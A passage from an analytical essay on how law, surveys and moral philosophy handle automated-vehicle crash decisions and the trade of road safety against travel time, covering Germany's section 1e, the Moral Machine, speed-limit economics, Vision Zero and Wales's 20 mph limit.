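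This distinction may be difficult to program. If a car can miss only one of two groups in the road ahead, sparing a group of five rather than a group of two might be acceptable, but swerving onto the pavement and killing a bystander to spare the five would not be. To tell these cases apart, the software has to identify who was in danger before it acted. But a planner compares new paths several times a second, so it may have no single original path to use for this.

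### What section 1e requires

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) is Germany's Road Traffic Act in its official edition. Parliament added section 1e in 2021. Under its second paragraph, a driverless vehicle must be able to follow traffic rules by itself and must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
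- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

This makes only part of the commission's ranking explicit law.

| Commission's rule | Section 1e |
|---|---|
| Human life has top priority | Included |
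| Preventing any injury to a person comes before animals and property | Only life has a stated rank |
| Animals come before ordinary property | Not included |
| No choice by personal features | Included, where lives are in danger |
| No offsetting of victims | Not included |
| Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | Not included |

Section 1e omits these rules, but they may still matter because the constitution protects human dignity regardless of what the Road Traffic Act contains.

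Section 1e also covers situations like the broken-down van in an earlier section. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to its "technical supervisor", a person who decides remotely whether to approve it, and sends data to inform the decision. In some situations the supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any that would endanger someone. Traffic behind the car may have to wait for the supervisor's decision.

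The Act's definition of a minimal risk condition is stricter than the engineering definition that Koopman criticised. Under the current text, the car must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights to achieve the greatest possible safety for its occupants, other road users and third parties. The original bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), left the occupants out of this definition.

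### How approval applies the ranking

The ranking has not changed since the 2021 bill. The text that the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes, including amendments up to 12 May 2026, has the same three requirements for accident avoidance. The law of 12 May also amended the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation on approving and operating these vehicles.

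Meeting Section 1e is a condition of approval. The manufacturer must formally declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority and in the operating manual that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, including the ranking. It must also carry out a risk assessment and show the authority how it did so. If the vehicle meets the requirements and the manufacturer has made the declaration, the authority grants an operating permit. The vehicle also needs registration and an approved operating area.

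The 2021 bill accepted only this national permit, while the current Act also accepts a European Union type approval. The ranking still applies, because compliance with the technical requirements is a separate condition. But two manufacturers could both declare that life has the highest priority and have planners that behave quite differently, because the declaration gives little information about how the software estimates danger to life.

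The rules have had little use so far. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 paper from the German parliament's research service, reports that manufacturers had not introduced driverless systems on a significant scale. Many German cities have test projects in public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026. European approval for driverless vehicles covers only small series, with a limit of 1,500 vehicles a year in the EU.

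The ranking also does not cover cars in which a driver must be ready to take over. Section 1a of the Act regulates these cars and has no equivalent list of priorities. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for such systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand.

A victim can get compensation without proving that a car ranked values wrongly. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries and damage even without fault, and that compulsory insurance covers the claim. This protects victims well, but it also means courts may settle many cases without examining the planner's priorities.

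### What the ranking leaves open

The ranking applies once some harm is unavoidable. At the crossing hidden by a parked van, any accident can still be avoided, and the car can continue, slow down or stop. Section 1e requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, but it doesn't set a number for acceptable risk or a limit on delay.

The commission set a minimum for licensing that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving, which it calls a "positive balance of risks". This does not determine how the remaining risk is shared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cause 100 deaths, 60 of vehicle occupants and 40 of pedestrians. Automated vehicles that caused 30 occupant deaths and 50 pedestrian deaths would have a positive balance, although more pedestrians would die.

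The commission also did not rank safety above everything else. In discussing whether drivers may override an automated system, it wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". It wanted the two to be balanced through democratic decisions, such as speed limits.

Even in an emergency, the ranking leaves much of the decision to the manufacturer. Suppose the car can hit a wall, with a 1% chance of killing its passenger, or pass so close to a cyclist that there is a 2% chance of killing the cyclist. Both options endanger a life, so putting life above property does not decide between them. The ban on weighing personal characteristics does not decide it either, because being a passenger is a role rather than a feature like age. The manufacturer could choose the lower risk, favour the passenger or favour the cyclist, and the wording of section 1e does not clearly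 exclude any of these.

The ban would rule out a ranking that favours the young, like the one in Evans and colleagues' example. It is less clear whether the ban applies to Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which gives less weight to people responsible for their own risk. Responsibility depends on what someone did, so it may not count as a personal characteristic.

A planner that predicts injuries could estimate harm more accurately if it used age, because an older person is more likely to die from the same impact than a young adult. In an unavoidable accident, though, it would then steer towards one person and away from another partly because of age. It seems easier to defend recognising a child well before any emergency and slowing down because children may run into the road. That uses age to predict movement, without ranking the child's life above anyone else's.

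### A dog, a tree and a street lamp

*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) shows how a ranking of principles can produce a specific action and an explanation for it. Its system, LeSAC, uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and is meant to help designers justify a car's behaviour to regulators. The paper's example uses hypothetical principles and does not model German law.

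In one scenario, a car carrying one passenger encounters a dog in the road. Braking hard may endanger the passenger. Swerving means hitting either a street lamp, which damages the lamp, or a tree, which damages the car. The researchers assume that hitting the tree does not endanger the passenger. Each norm in the model rests on a principle. The passenger's safety ranks above the dog's life, which ranks above property.

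| Norm | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| Keep the passenger safe, so do not brake hard | Citizens' safety comes first |
| Do not hurt the dog, so brake hard | Animals' lives outrank property |
| Do not hurt the dog; if the car need not brake hard, swerve | Animals' lives outrank property |
| When swerving, hit the tree and spare the lamp | Animals' lives outrank property |
| When swerving, hit the lamp and spare the car | Animals' lives outrank property |

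The top two norms conflict. LeSAC compares the principles behind the last norm in each argument, so the passenger's safety takes priority and the car must not brake hard. In deontic logic, an obligation implies a permission, so the car is also permitted not to brake hard. That permission, together with the duty not to hurt the dog, creates an obligation to swerve.

The same principle supports hitting the tree and hitting the lamp, and the car cannot do both, so the ranking does not favor either option. The model then uses the manufacturer's preference. Yu and Lu suppose the manufacturer would rather damage its car, which insurance may cover, than public property, so the car hits the tree. Without this preference, hitting the lamp could also have been acceptable.

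The model also includes a legal ban on deliberately harming animals, which ranks below the passenger's safety and above the ethical principle about animals and property. The researchers attach this ban only to the statement that a dog is a living thing, so it does not affect the choice. Attaching it to the duty not to hurt the dog would not change the result, because the passenger's safety outranks the ban.

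The result depends much more on the assumption about the tree. In a real car, hitting a tree is usually more dangerous for the passenger than braking hard. If the model included that danger, the principle that ruled out hard braking would also rule out hitting the tree. With the lamp ruled out for the same reason, the car might have to hit the dog, which the German commission's rules would allow. The model also doesn't include gentle braking as an option, and it treats danger as either present or absent, much as Bench-Capon and Modgil's model uses plus and minus labels.

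The result also depends on how things are classified. In another example, Yu and Lu start with a rule that a car should protect its driver before a pet dog. If software replaces the driver, the rule no longer makes sense, because the software is property and the dog is alive. The order of principles stays the same, but the dog now comes first. An explanation that lists the norms and principles would make such mistakes easier to find, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true.

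### What people choose in the Moral Machine

German law prohibits some choices that many people say they would make. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session on their website had 13 dilemmas. Each dilemma showed a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and users chose who should die.

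The dilemmas varied nine features. Six were the number of people, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The other three compared humans with pets, passengers with pedestrians, and swerving with staying on course. This variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. Section 1e also puts humans before animals, but it forbids favoring the young and does not directly address the number of lives.

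The preferences also differed between countries. The researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included many Asian countries. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America. People in more individualistic countries cared more about saving the larger group. In countries with greater economic inequality, users made a sharper distinction between characters of high and low social status.

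The last finding is a good reason not to turn the results directly into law. A car that copied these preferences would protect poor people less in the countries where they may already be worst off. The ban on ranking people by personal features protects them from a majority that holds such preferences.

### What people approve and what they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) studied a conflict between passengers and pedestrians. They ran six online surveys in the United States between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 participants, and paid each participant 25 cents.

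In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many people would be saved, averaging only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. But people were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them.

| Likelihood of buying, on a scale up to 100 | Median answer |
|---|---|
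| Car that protects its passengers | 50 |
| Car that minimises deaths, with a family member on board | 19 |
| Car without government regulation of such choices | 59 |
| Car that regulation requires to minimise deaths | 21 |

The top two rows come from one survey and the bottom two from another. In a further survey, people divided 100 points among kinds of car. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people would like others to accept a risk that they themselves would avoid.

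They warn that a law requiring such sacrifices could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying safer cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary automated cars prevent 90% of the deaths that human drivers cause, and self-sacrificing ones prevent 90.1%. If half of all drivers switch to the ordinary version, deaths fall from 100 to 55. If 49% switch to the self-sacrificing version, deaths fall only to about 56, so losing one buyer in fifty more than cancels the benefit of self-sacrifice.

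This problem may be smaller under section 1e. The German federal government assumed in its 2021 bill that private citizens would not own these vehicles in the foreseeable future. Someone taking a five-minute robotaxi trip may pay less attention to a remote risk than someone choosing a family car, although bad publicity could still put passengers off. A law requiring people to sacrifice themselves would also be hard to justify, given the German commission's view that nobody has a duty to do so.

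### Whether surveys should guide the law

The samples are an obvious weakness, though better sampling could correct it. Moral Machine users chose to take part and were mostly young, educated men, while Bonnefon and colleagues recruited Americans from one paid online platform. The large number of answers in the Moral Machine reduces random error but does not make its users representative.

The design of the questions is harder to defend. The survey scenarios treated outcomes as certain, whereas a real planner has only estimates and may not be able to distinguish a 30-year-old pedestrian from a 60-year-old. The Moral Machine also forced users to choose between the characters. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), most people chose to treat different lives equally when given that option. So a person who spares the younger character when forced to choose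 may still support a law that prohibits choosing by age.

One reply is that a simplified experiment can isolate a feature that can't be separated from the others in a real crash. For instance, it can show that age influences people's judgements, even if no real car faces the choice shown. That is useful for understanding opinion, but an engineer can't work out from it how to set a weight.

Another reply comes from Awad and colleagues, who argued that regulators should know what people think, even if they decide not to follow it, because people may refuse to use cars whose rules they find offensive. On this view, surveys help governments see which decisions need careful explanation. Germany would have to explain why a car may not favour a child over an older adult, but could expect broad support for putting people before animals.

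Public opinion can also change. Bonnefon and colleagues noted that their results came from the beginning of a new public debate and might not last. Even with a perfect survey, governments would still have to combine conflicting views, as with the voting methods for traffic signals.

### The ISO guidance and the British safety principles

The international standard ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), is voluntary guidance on ethics for designers of automated vehicles. It covers only cars that can drive themselves on any road and in all conditions, which today's robotaxis cannot do. It does not require particular outcomes, and designers may adapt its values to their own country or organisation.

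The standard's recommended ranking of values puts human dignity first, followed by freedom of mobility and decision-making, equity, social progress, and only then security and safety. Privacy and sustainability come last. If this order were applied strictly, a gain in mobility would outweigh any loss of safety. That is clearly not the intent, because the standard's stated purpose is to increase road safety, and under its example rules cars drive defensively and accept longer trips. A designer who copied the ranked list into a planner would get behaviour that conflicts with the rest of the standard.

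For unavoidable collisions, the ISO standard comes much closer to the German rules. Under the standard, protecting life comes before preventing property damage, and the car must not decide by age, gender, or physical or mental status. But one of the standard's example policies has the car compare the number of lives when the difference is evident, so it could kill one person to save five. The German commission prohibits this kind of offsetting.

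If the numbers are equal, the car follows "first in, first out" and tries to avoid whomever it detected first. This rule is quick and uses no personal features, but it may still give less protection to people who are harder to see. Sensors may detect someone in a bright jacket before someone in dark clothes, and an adult before a child hidden behind a parked car.

The standard's guidance on traffic law is also inconsistent. One example policy lets a car break traffic law to limit harm to others, but the explanation of the underlying maxim excludes unlawful acts because other people would not expect them. Section 1e is clearer, since the car stops and a human supervisor decides, but this would take too long to help in the last second before a collision.

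Britain has started from the overall standard of driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to implement the full regulatory scheme in the second half of 2027.

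A careful and competent driver is a more demanding comparison than the average driver, whose record includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The standard also covers everyday driving, including the approach to a hidden crossing, where the German ranking gives little guidance. But careful drivers accept some risk on every trip, so regulators still need to decide how much a machine may take. The British Act does not rank people, animals and property as the German commission did. Two careful drivers might also choose differently between hitting a wall and hitting a cyclist, and the comparison would not show which choice a car should copy.

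## Speed limits and the trade of lives for time

The German commission left the balance between safety and freedom to democratic decisions, and gave speed limits as an example. American lawmakers have set speed limits for motor vehicles since 1901, when Connecticut passed the first ones. A government that ranked life strictly above travel time would keep lowering its limits as long as each cut prevented any deaths. In practice, governments stop well before that point and accept some deaths in exchange for faster travel. Economists have tried to measure how much time a society wants to save in return for accepting those deaths, and philosophers disagree about whether the trade is morally permissible.

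### Forty states choose a faster limit

In 1974, the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987, it let states raise the limit to 65 mph only on rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside cities, and forty states did so.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, used this decision to estimate how much the states valued a life. They reasoned that a state that chose the higher limit must have valued the hours it gained more than the lives it lost. The value of the hours gained per extra death is therefore an upper bound on that state's value of a statistical life, which is the amount a society spends, or says it would spend, per death prevented when risks are small and spread over many people.

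Comparing speeds with deaths is misleading, because drivers slow down when a road is dangerous, for instance in bad weather. In the raw data, speeds and deaths were almost unrelated. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore looked only at changes that followed from the new limit. They compared rural interstates in 21 states that raised the limit with rural interstates in seven states that kept it at 55 mph, and with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where states could not raise it.

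On the affected roads, speeds rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and death rates by roughly 35%. The states gained about 125,000 hours of travel time for each life lost.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone's companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), contains the numbers behind this ratio. Before the change, people in the adopting states spent about 1.18 million hours on rural interstates for every death there. A 10% rise in deaths went with a fall of 1% to 1.1% in travel time, so people saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices, with a sampling error of about a third.

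In the terms used earlier, this is a weight of at most 450 million seconds of travel per death. That is just over 14 years, while someone who dies with 40 years left to live loses nearly three times as much, about 350,000 hours. The Urban Institute's *65 mph* (1989) made a similar comparison and concluded that the higher limit took away at least as much time as it saved, once the years lost to deaths and injuries were included.

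### Whether the states knew what they were choosing

The estimate reflects people's values only if lawmakers understood the trade and chose as a typical voter would have. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible. A widely circulated 1984 report had described the effects of higher limits, and none of the states they studied later reversed its decision.

Drivers notice a shorter trip every week but may never notice a slightly higher risk, so the fact that no state went back is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the harm also falls on other people. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, studied speed limit increases in the western United States in 1987 and 1996 and counted the effects of pollution as well as crashes. Raising a limit by 10 mph increased speeds by 3 to 4 mph, fatal accidents by 34% to 60%, and fetal death rates near the affected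 roads by 9%. The costs to society were two to seven times the benefits.

Many drivers still benefited from going faster. Van Benthem calculates that this was true for anyone who valued a statistical life at up to $6 million, counting only their own costs and benefits. When everyone's costs and benefits are counted, the higher limits were justified only if a statistical life was valued at no more than $0.9 million to $2 million. If voters thought mainly about their own trips, the 1987 decisions are evidence of what they would accept for themselves, but much weaker evidence of what they would think fair to impose on others.

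The estimates for individual states also range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that chance could explain the whole spread. Only three of the 21 results were statistically significant, and those three averaged $2.31 million, against $1.14 million for all 21. If journals had published only the significant results, the published average would have been about twice as high. Anyone who uses a published value of life in a formula should allow for this bias.

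### Turning thirty seconds into a sum of money

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value that analysts use to assess a regulation or a road project. The current figure is $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to lower their risk of death by one in a million, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure values small changes in risk and is not a price for the right to kill a particular person.

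Suppose a lower speed limit on one road delays 20,000 drivers by 30 seconds each day. That adds up to about 60,800 hours a year. If an hour is worth $20, the delay costs $1.2 million a year. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the lower limit is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death every 11.7 years. Any injuries it prevented would make it easier to justify.

At the rate the states accepted in 1987, 125,000 hours per death, the same limit would instead have to prevent a death about every two years. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the states' $1.54 million is a little over $3 million today, less than a quarter of the department's figure. Higher incomes explain some of the gap, since richer people pay more for safety, but an analyst using the department's current figure would probably have advised against the 1987 increase.

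The calculation also assumes that 30 seconds is worth exactly one 120th of an hour. Many drivers would not notice a delay that short. If it does none of them any harm, 20,000 such delays do no harm either, and the lower limit does not have to save any lives to be justified. But it seems safer to give even short delays some weight, because otherwise a government could add one unnoticeable delay after another until the trip took an extra hour.

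### Sweden's refusal to make the trade

In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Claes Tingvall, who led the work on the policy, and Narelle Haworth explained its ethical basis in a 1999 paper, *Vision Zero: An Ethical Approach to Safety and Mobility*. They hold that a society may never exchange life and health for other benefits. In their view, planners should first make a road safe and then allow as much mobility as its safety permits, rather than weigh mobility against safety.

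The reasoning starts from the human body. People will always make mistakes, and a body can absorb only so much force, so the road system has to keep the force of a crash below the level that kills. Tingvall and Haworth derive long-term speed limits from the worst crash that a road makes possible:

| Possible crash | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
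| Cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | More than 100 km/h |

Responsibility also shifts toward the system's designers. Road users must still obey the rules, but if they don't and people get hurt, the designers have to change the system.

This principle is closer to a threshold than to strict priority for safety. It tolerates crashes that cause only minor injuries, and once a road is safe enough, speed can decide between the remaining options. A country can also spend money to make higher speeds safe. Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, which prevented head-on collisions and cut deaths on those roads by roughly three quarters. Traffic can then go faster without breaking the principle, and taxpayers fund the barriers so that drivers don't have to accept slower travel or a higher risk of death.

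Road deaths in Sweden fell 61%, from 541 in 1997 to about 210 in 2024. That is one of the best records in the world, but progress was slower than planned. The first interim target was at most 270 deaths in 2007, and 471 people died that year. Great Britain had no national equivalent of Sweden's Vision Zero policy for most of the period, yet its road deaths fell 55%, from about 3,600 to 1,600. The policy may therefore explain only part of Sweden's improvement. Safer cars and better emergency medicine helped both countries.

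Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised the main objection in *Can Injury Prevention Efforts Go Too Far?* (1999). Preventing the last road deaths could cost so much that it took money from other ways of saving lives. It could also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Overall mortality might then rise. In an invented example, if $300 million spent on barriers prevented ten deaths and the same sum spent on hospitals prevented 100, a government that chose the barriers to reduce road deaths would save 90 fewer lives.

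The objection compares lives with other lives rather than with money, so even a government that cared only about saving lives would have to accept it. How much it counts against Vision Zero depends on where the money would otherwise go. A finance ministry that cancels a barrier may use the savings for a tax cut or a concert hall, which would not help hospital patients.

Sweden has not applied the principle completely. The goal has no final deadline, many roads still have limits above those in the table, and the transport administration uses cost-benefit analysis, which puts a monetary value on preventing a death, to help compare projects. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson argue in *Vision Zero: Is It Irrational?* (2007) that a goal can be rational even if nobody expects to reach it fully, provided it motivates people and lets them measure their progress. That is a good defence of the goal,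 but anyone who uses it has to give up the claim that Sweden never trades lives for anything else.

### Wales slows its streets to 20 mph

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default limit from 30 to 20 mph on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy streets with streetlights. The length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to 13,000 km (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*).

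Drivers slowed down by much less than 10 mph. The Transport for Wales report *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025) found that average speeds on main through roads fell from 28.7 to 24.9 mph. It also measured travel times on 15 routes, in both directions and at both rush hours. Of the 60 average times, 57 rose between spring 2023 and autumn 2024, all by less than four minutes and 44 of them by no more than two. The largest percentage increase was 15.4%, on the morning trip from Coedpoeth to a hospital in Wrexham. Travel times became more predictable in 45 of the 60 cases.

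There were 378 casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads in Wales from April to June 2026, down 35% from 584 in the same months of 2023. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* describes the latest figures as the lowest on record outside the pandemic. The two kinds of road have to be counted together because most 30 mph streets became 20 mph ones.

Casualties on these roads had been falling for a decade, so a comparison with places that kept the old default is more informative. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by the Welsh parliament's research service, gives these changes in casualties between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, using averages over four quarters:

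| Nation | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −23.8% | +4.4% |
| England | −5.2% | −3.1% |
| Scotland | +3.1% | −6.4% |

The sharp fall occurred only in the nation that changed its default speed limit, and only on the roads where the limit changed. The change therefore likely had a real effect, although some of the drop could come from people driving less or choosing other routes. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer*, updated in July 2026, warns against confident claims about causes, partly because little official data exists on how much traffic uses roads with each limit. It recommends comparing the three years before the change with the three years after.

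Critics of Wales's 20mph limit cite totals for all roads. *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* (Price, 2026) reports that 91 people died on Welsh roads in 2025, seven more than the year before. Chance alone can easily produce a change of that size, and the total includes roads the policy did not affect. Reform, a political party, wants Wales to scrap the limit after 1,361 people died or were seriously injured in 2025, according to *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026).

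In 2023, one Welsh police force changed how it classifies serious injuries, so counts are hard to compare over time. Using figures adjusted for this change, Senedd Research found that deaths and serious injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 17.4% up to the end of 2024. Peters's later article *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* (2026) notes that statisticians have since queried injury records from another force, South Wales Police.

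Nobody can yet calculate the Welsh equivalent of 125,000 hours per life, because the traffic data is missing. As a hypothetical example, if a million drivers each lost two minutes a day, they would lose about 12 million hours a year. At $14.2 million per life and $20 per hour, the limit would have to prevent 17 deaths a year to make up for that time, if only deaths and lost time counted. At the 1987 rate of 125,000 hours per life, it would have to prevent 97, more than died on all Welsh roads in 2025. Counting injuries would lower both numbers.

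The Welsh policy, usually described as slowing drivers down to protect pedestrians, may also have protected the people it slows down. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports that drivers and passengers account for the biggest fall in casualties, with about 400 fewer killed or injured in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. If the limit caused much of that fall, many of those who lost time also gained safety, which makes the delay easier to justify to them.

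Since 2024, the government has also let councils consider restoring 30 mph limits on selected roads. An independent evaluator was due to begin judging the quality of the traffic data in October 2026, according to the Welsh Government (2026), and the final evaluation is due in 2029.

### Headaches and human lives

In *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross uses speed limits to defend the view that it could be right to let one person die to spare a huge number of others a moderate headache. Most people say that no number of headaches would be enough.

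Norcross replies that people who reject trading a life for headaches already accept a very similar trade. A national speed limit of 50 mph would save many American lives, yet most people see no duty to impose one, because it would inconvenience so many drivers. Each driver's inconvenience is small, and arguably no worse than a headache. Anyone who accepts a higher limit must therefore either accept trading a life for headaches or identify a moral difference between the two cases.

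Norcross has another argument that doesn't involve roads. It uses a series of harms, from death down to a headache, each slightly less bad than the one before. One death seems less bad than some large number of people becoming paralysed. That seems less bad than an even larger number losing a leg, and so on. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, then enough headaches are worse than one death. An opponent has to say at which step larger numbers stop mattering, or deny that "worse than" carries over. Both options are uncomfortable, and the first is especially hard because neighbouring harms are so alike.

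A more obvious weakness of the argument from speed limits is that people may be wrong to accept current limits, as van Benthem's figures suggest. Supporters of Vision Zero could agree with Norcross that the two cases are alike and conclude that both trades are wrong. But even they would probably not want a limit of 10 mph everywhere, and the same argument could be made from whatever limit they accept.

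### Risk accepted in advance and harm to a known person

Another reply is that a speed limit spreads a small risk over everyone, while the headache case abandons a particular person. T. M. Scanlon gives a well-known example of the second kind of case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The station can free Jones at once only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones suffers.

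Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and does not add them up. Applied to speed limits, this test seems to favour the person who dies, since no driver's loss of a few minutes compares with the loss of a life. Johann Frick avoids that result in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by asking what each person could expect before anyone knows who will be hurt. If the policy's expected benefits outweigh its risks for everybody at that stage, nobody has a strong complaint against it.

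The 1987 figures show what the trade might look like for one driver. Someone who drives 5,000 miles a year on rural interstates saves 3 hours and 20 minutes by driving at 62.5 mph instead of 60. At one death per 125,000 hours saved, the extra risk of death is about 1 in 37,500 a year if drivers share it equally. A driver might accept that, but one who valued safety at the US Department of Transportation's rate would not, because the risk would count as a loss of about $380 and the time, at $20 an hour, as a gain of $67.

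The trade also has to be good for everyone. A child who walks to school bears part of the risk from faster traffic and may save no time. Faster driving benefits the driver but harms others, which is why van Benthem's private and social figures differ so much. Judging by prospects could therefore justify a fast limit more easily on a motorway, where nearly everyone at risk is also travelling, than on a street with houses. The Welsh limit and the American one may both pass this test.

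Sophia Reibetanz argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that when a policy is certain to harm somebody, that person's complaint should count in full even though nobody yet knows who it is. If ten million people take the 1-in-37,500 risk, about 267 of them will die each year. The government can be practically certain that some people will die, even though it cannot name them beforehand.

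Suppose a perfect forecast listed the night before everyone who would die. Frick's approach would then treat the same deaths differently, although only people's knowledge has changed. Defenders can reply that knowledge matters, because without the list the government can honestly tell each person that the policy was a good bet for them. The German commission drew a similar line when it allowed programming that lowers everyone's risk but not the sacrifice of particular people. Critics may still find it odd that a government could make a policy easier to justify by not finding out who will die because of it.

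### Strict priority when nothing is certain

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith give a different argument against absolute moral rules, specifically the rule that killing an innocent person is wrong however much good it does. They imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and whom you can stop only by shooting. Suppose that shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill the ten and forbidden if the skier is innocent, but you cannot be sure of the skier's intentions.

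If the rule forbids any action with some chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids far too much, because every car trip carries such a chance, even a slow one by a careful driver. Comparing options under strict priority does not help much either, because two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk to life, so convenience and pleasure would almost never count. A drive to buy food might be allowed, since going hungry is also dangerous, but a drive to a concert would be forbidden unless staying at home were at least as dangerous.

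The rule could instead apply only when a death is certain. Then it would almost never apply to driving, since no driver sets off knowing that the trip will kill someone.

A threshold for the acceptable risk of killing an innocent person can permit each of two actions but forbid doing both. Suppose shooting is permissible if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Jackson and Smith add a second skier, who threatens a different group of ten. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

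Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) generalises the problem to any theory that gives one kind of reason infinitely more weight than another. Such a theory risks being irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding, or committed to pairs of actions that are permissible separately but forbidden together. A road safety rule would face the first problem if it covered only certain deaths, the second if it covered any risk, and the third if it covered only risks above a threshold. Giving safety a finite weight avoids all three, because two small risks then count twice as much as one. But a large enough gain in time can then outweigh a life, which the absolutist wanted to rule out.

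### Small risks that add up

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argue that an absolutist should consider each possible victim separately, because the rule against killing protects individuals. Each skier's claim then depends only on that skier's own 4% chance of being innocent, which is below the threshold, so shooting both is permissible and the contradiction is resolved.

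This works when the risks fall on different people, but it doesn't cap the total risk. Suppose a trip is acceptable if its chance of killing someone is below 1 in 10 million. A country with 50 million trips a day, each just under that limit, could have almost five deaths a day, or about 1,800 a year, even though every driver follows the rule.

Risks can also add up for one person. Someone who meets ten cars a day for 50 years has 182,500 encounters. If each carries an injury risk of 0.9 in a million, the chance of at least one injury is about 15%, even though no driver has exceeded a limit of one in a million. A lifetime limit for each pedestrian would cap the total risk, but whether a driver may pass would then depend on how many cars the pedestrian has already met. Once the limit was reached, the next driver would have to stop for a risk that thousands of earlier drivers were free to impose.

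It is also unclear what counts as one action. A courier making ten deliveries poses the same danger to other people however the trips are counted, but might exceed the threshold if the whole day counts as one trip and stay well below it if each delivery counts separately.

Thresholds may still be useful to a government, which can set the limit with the total in mind and lower it when traffic grows. The government also has to decide whether the same limit should apply to an urgent trip to hospital and a drive for ice cream. If it allows more risk for the more important trip, the limit depends on how important the trip is, so the threshold works more like a weight.

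### Limits that are on a par

Both the economists' calculation and Norcross's argument assume that time and life can be compared. Many philosophers think some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures them. People can still compare options without such a unit. For example, a speed limit that saves ten lives and delays one driver by a second is clearly better than one that does neither.

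Closer cases are harder. Suppose a town can choose between these two plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Deaths per decade | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 minutes |
| B | 3 | 17 minutes |

After careful thought, the council finds neither plan better. If the plans were exactly equal, any improvement to B would make it the better one. But cutting five seconds from B's average trip would probably leave the council still undecided, so the plans do not seem to be equal.

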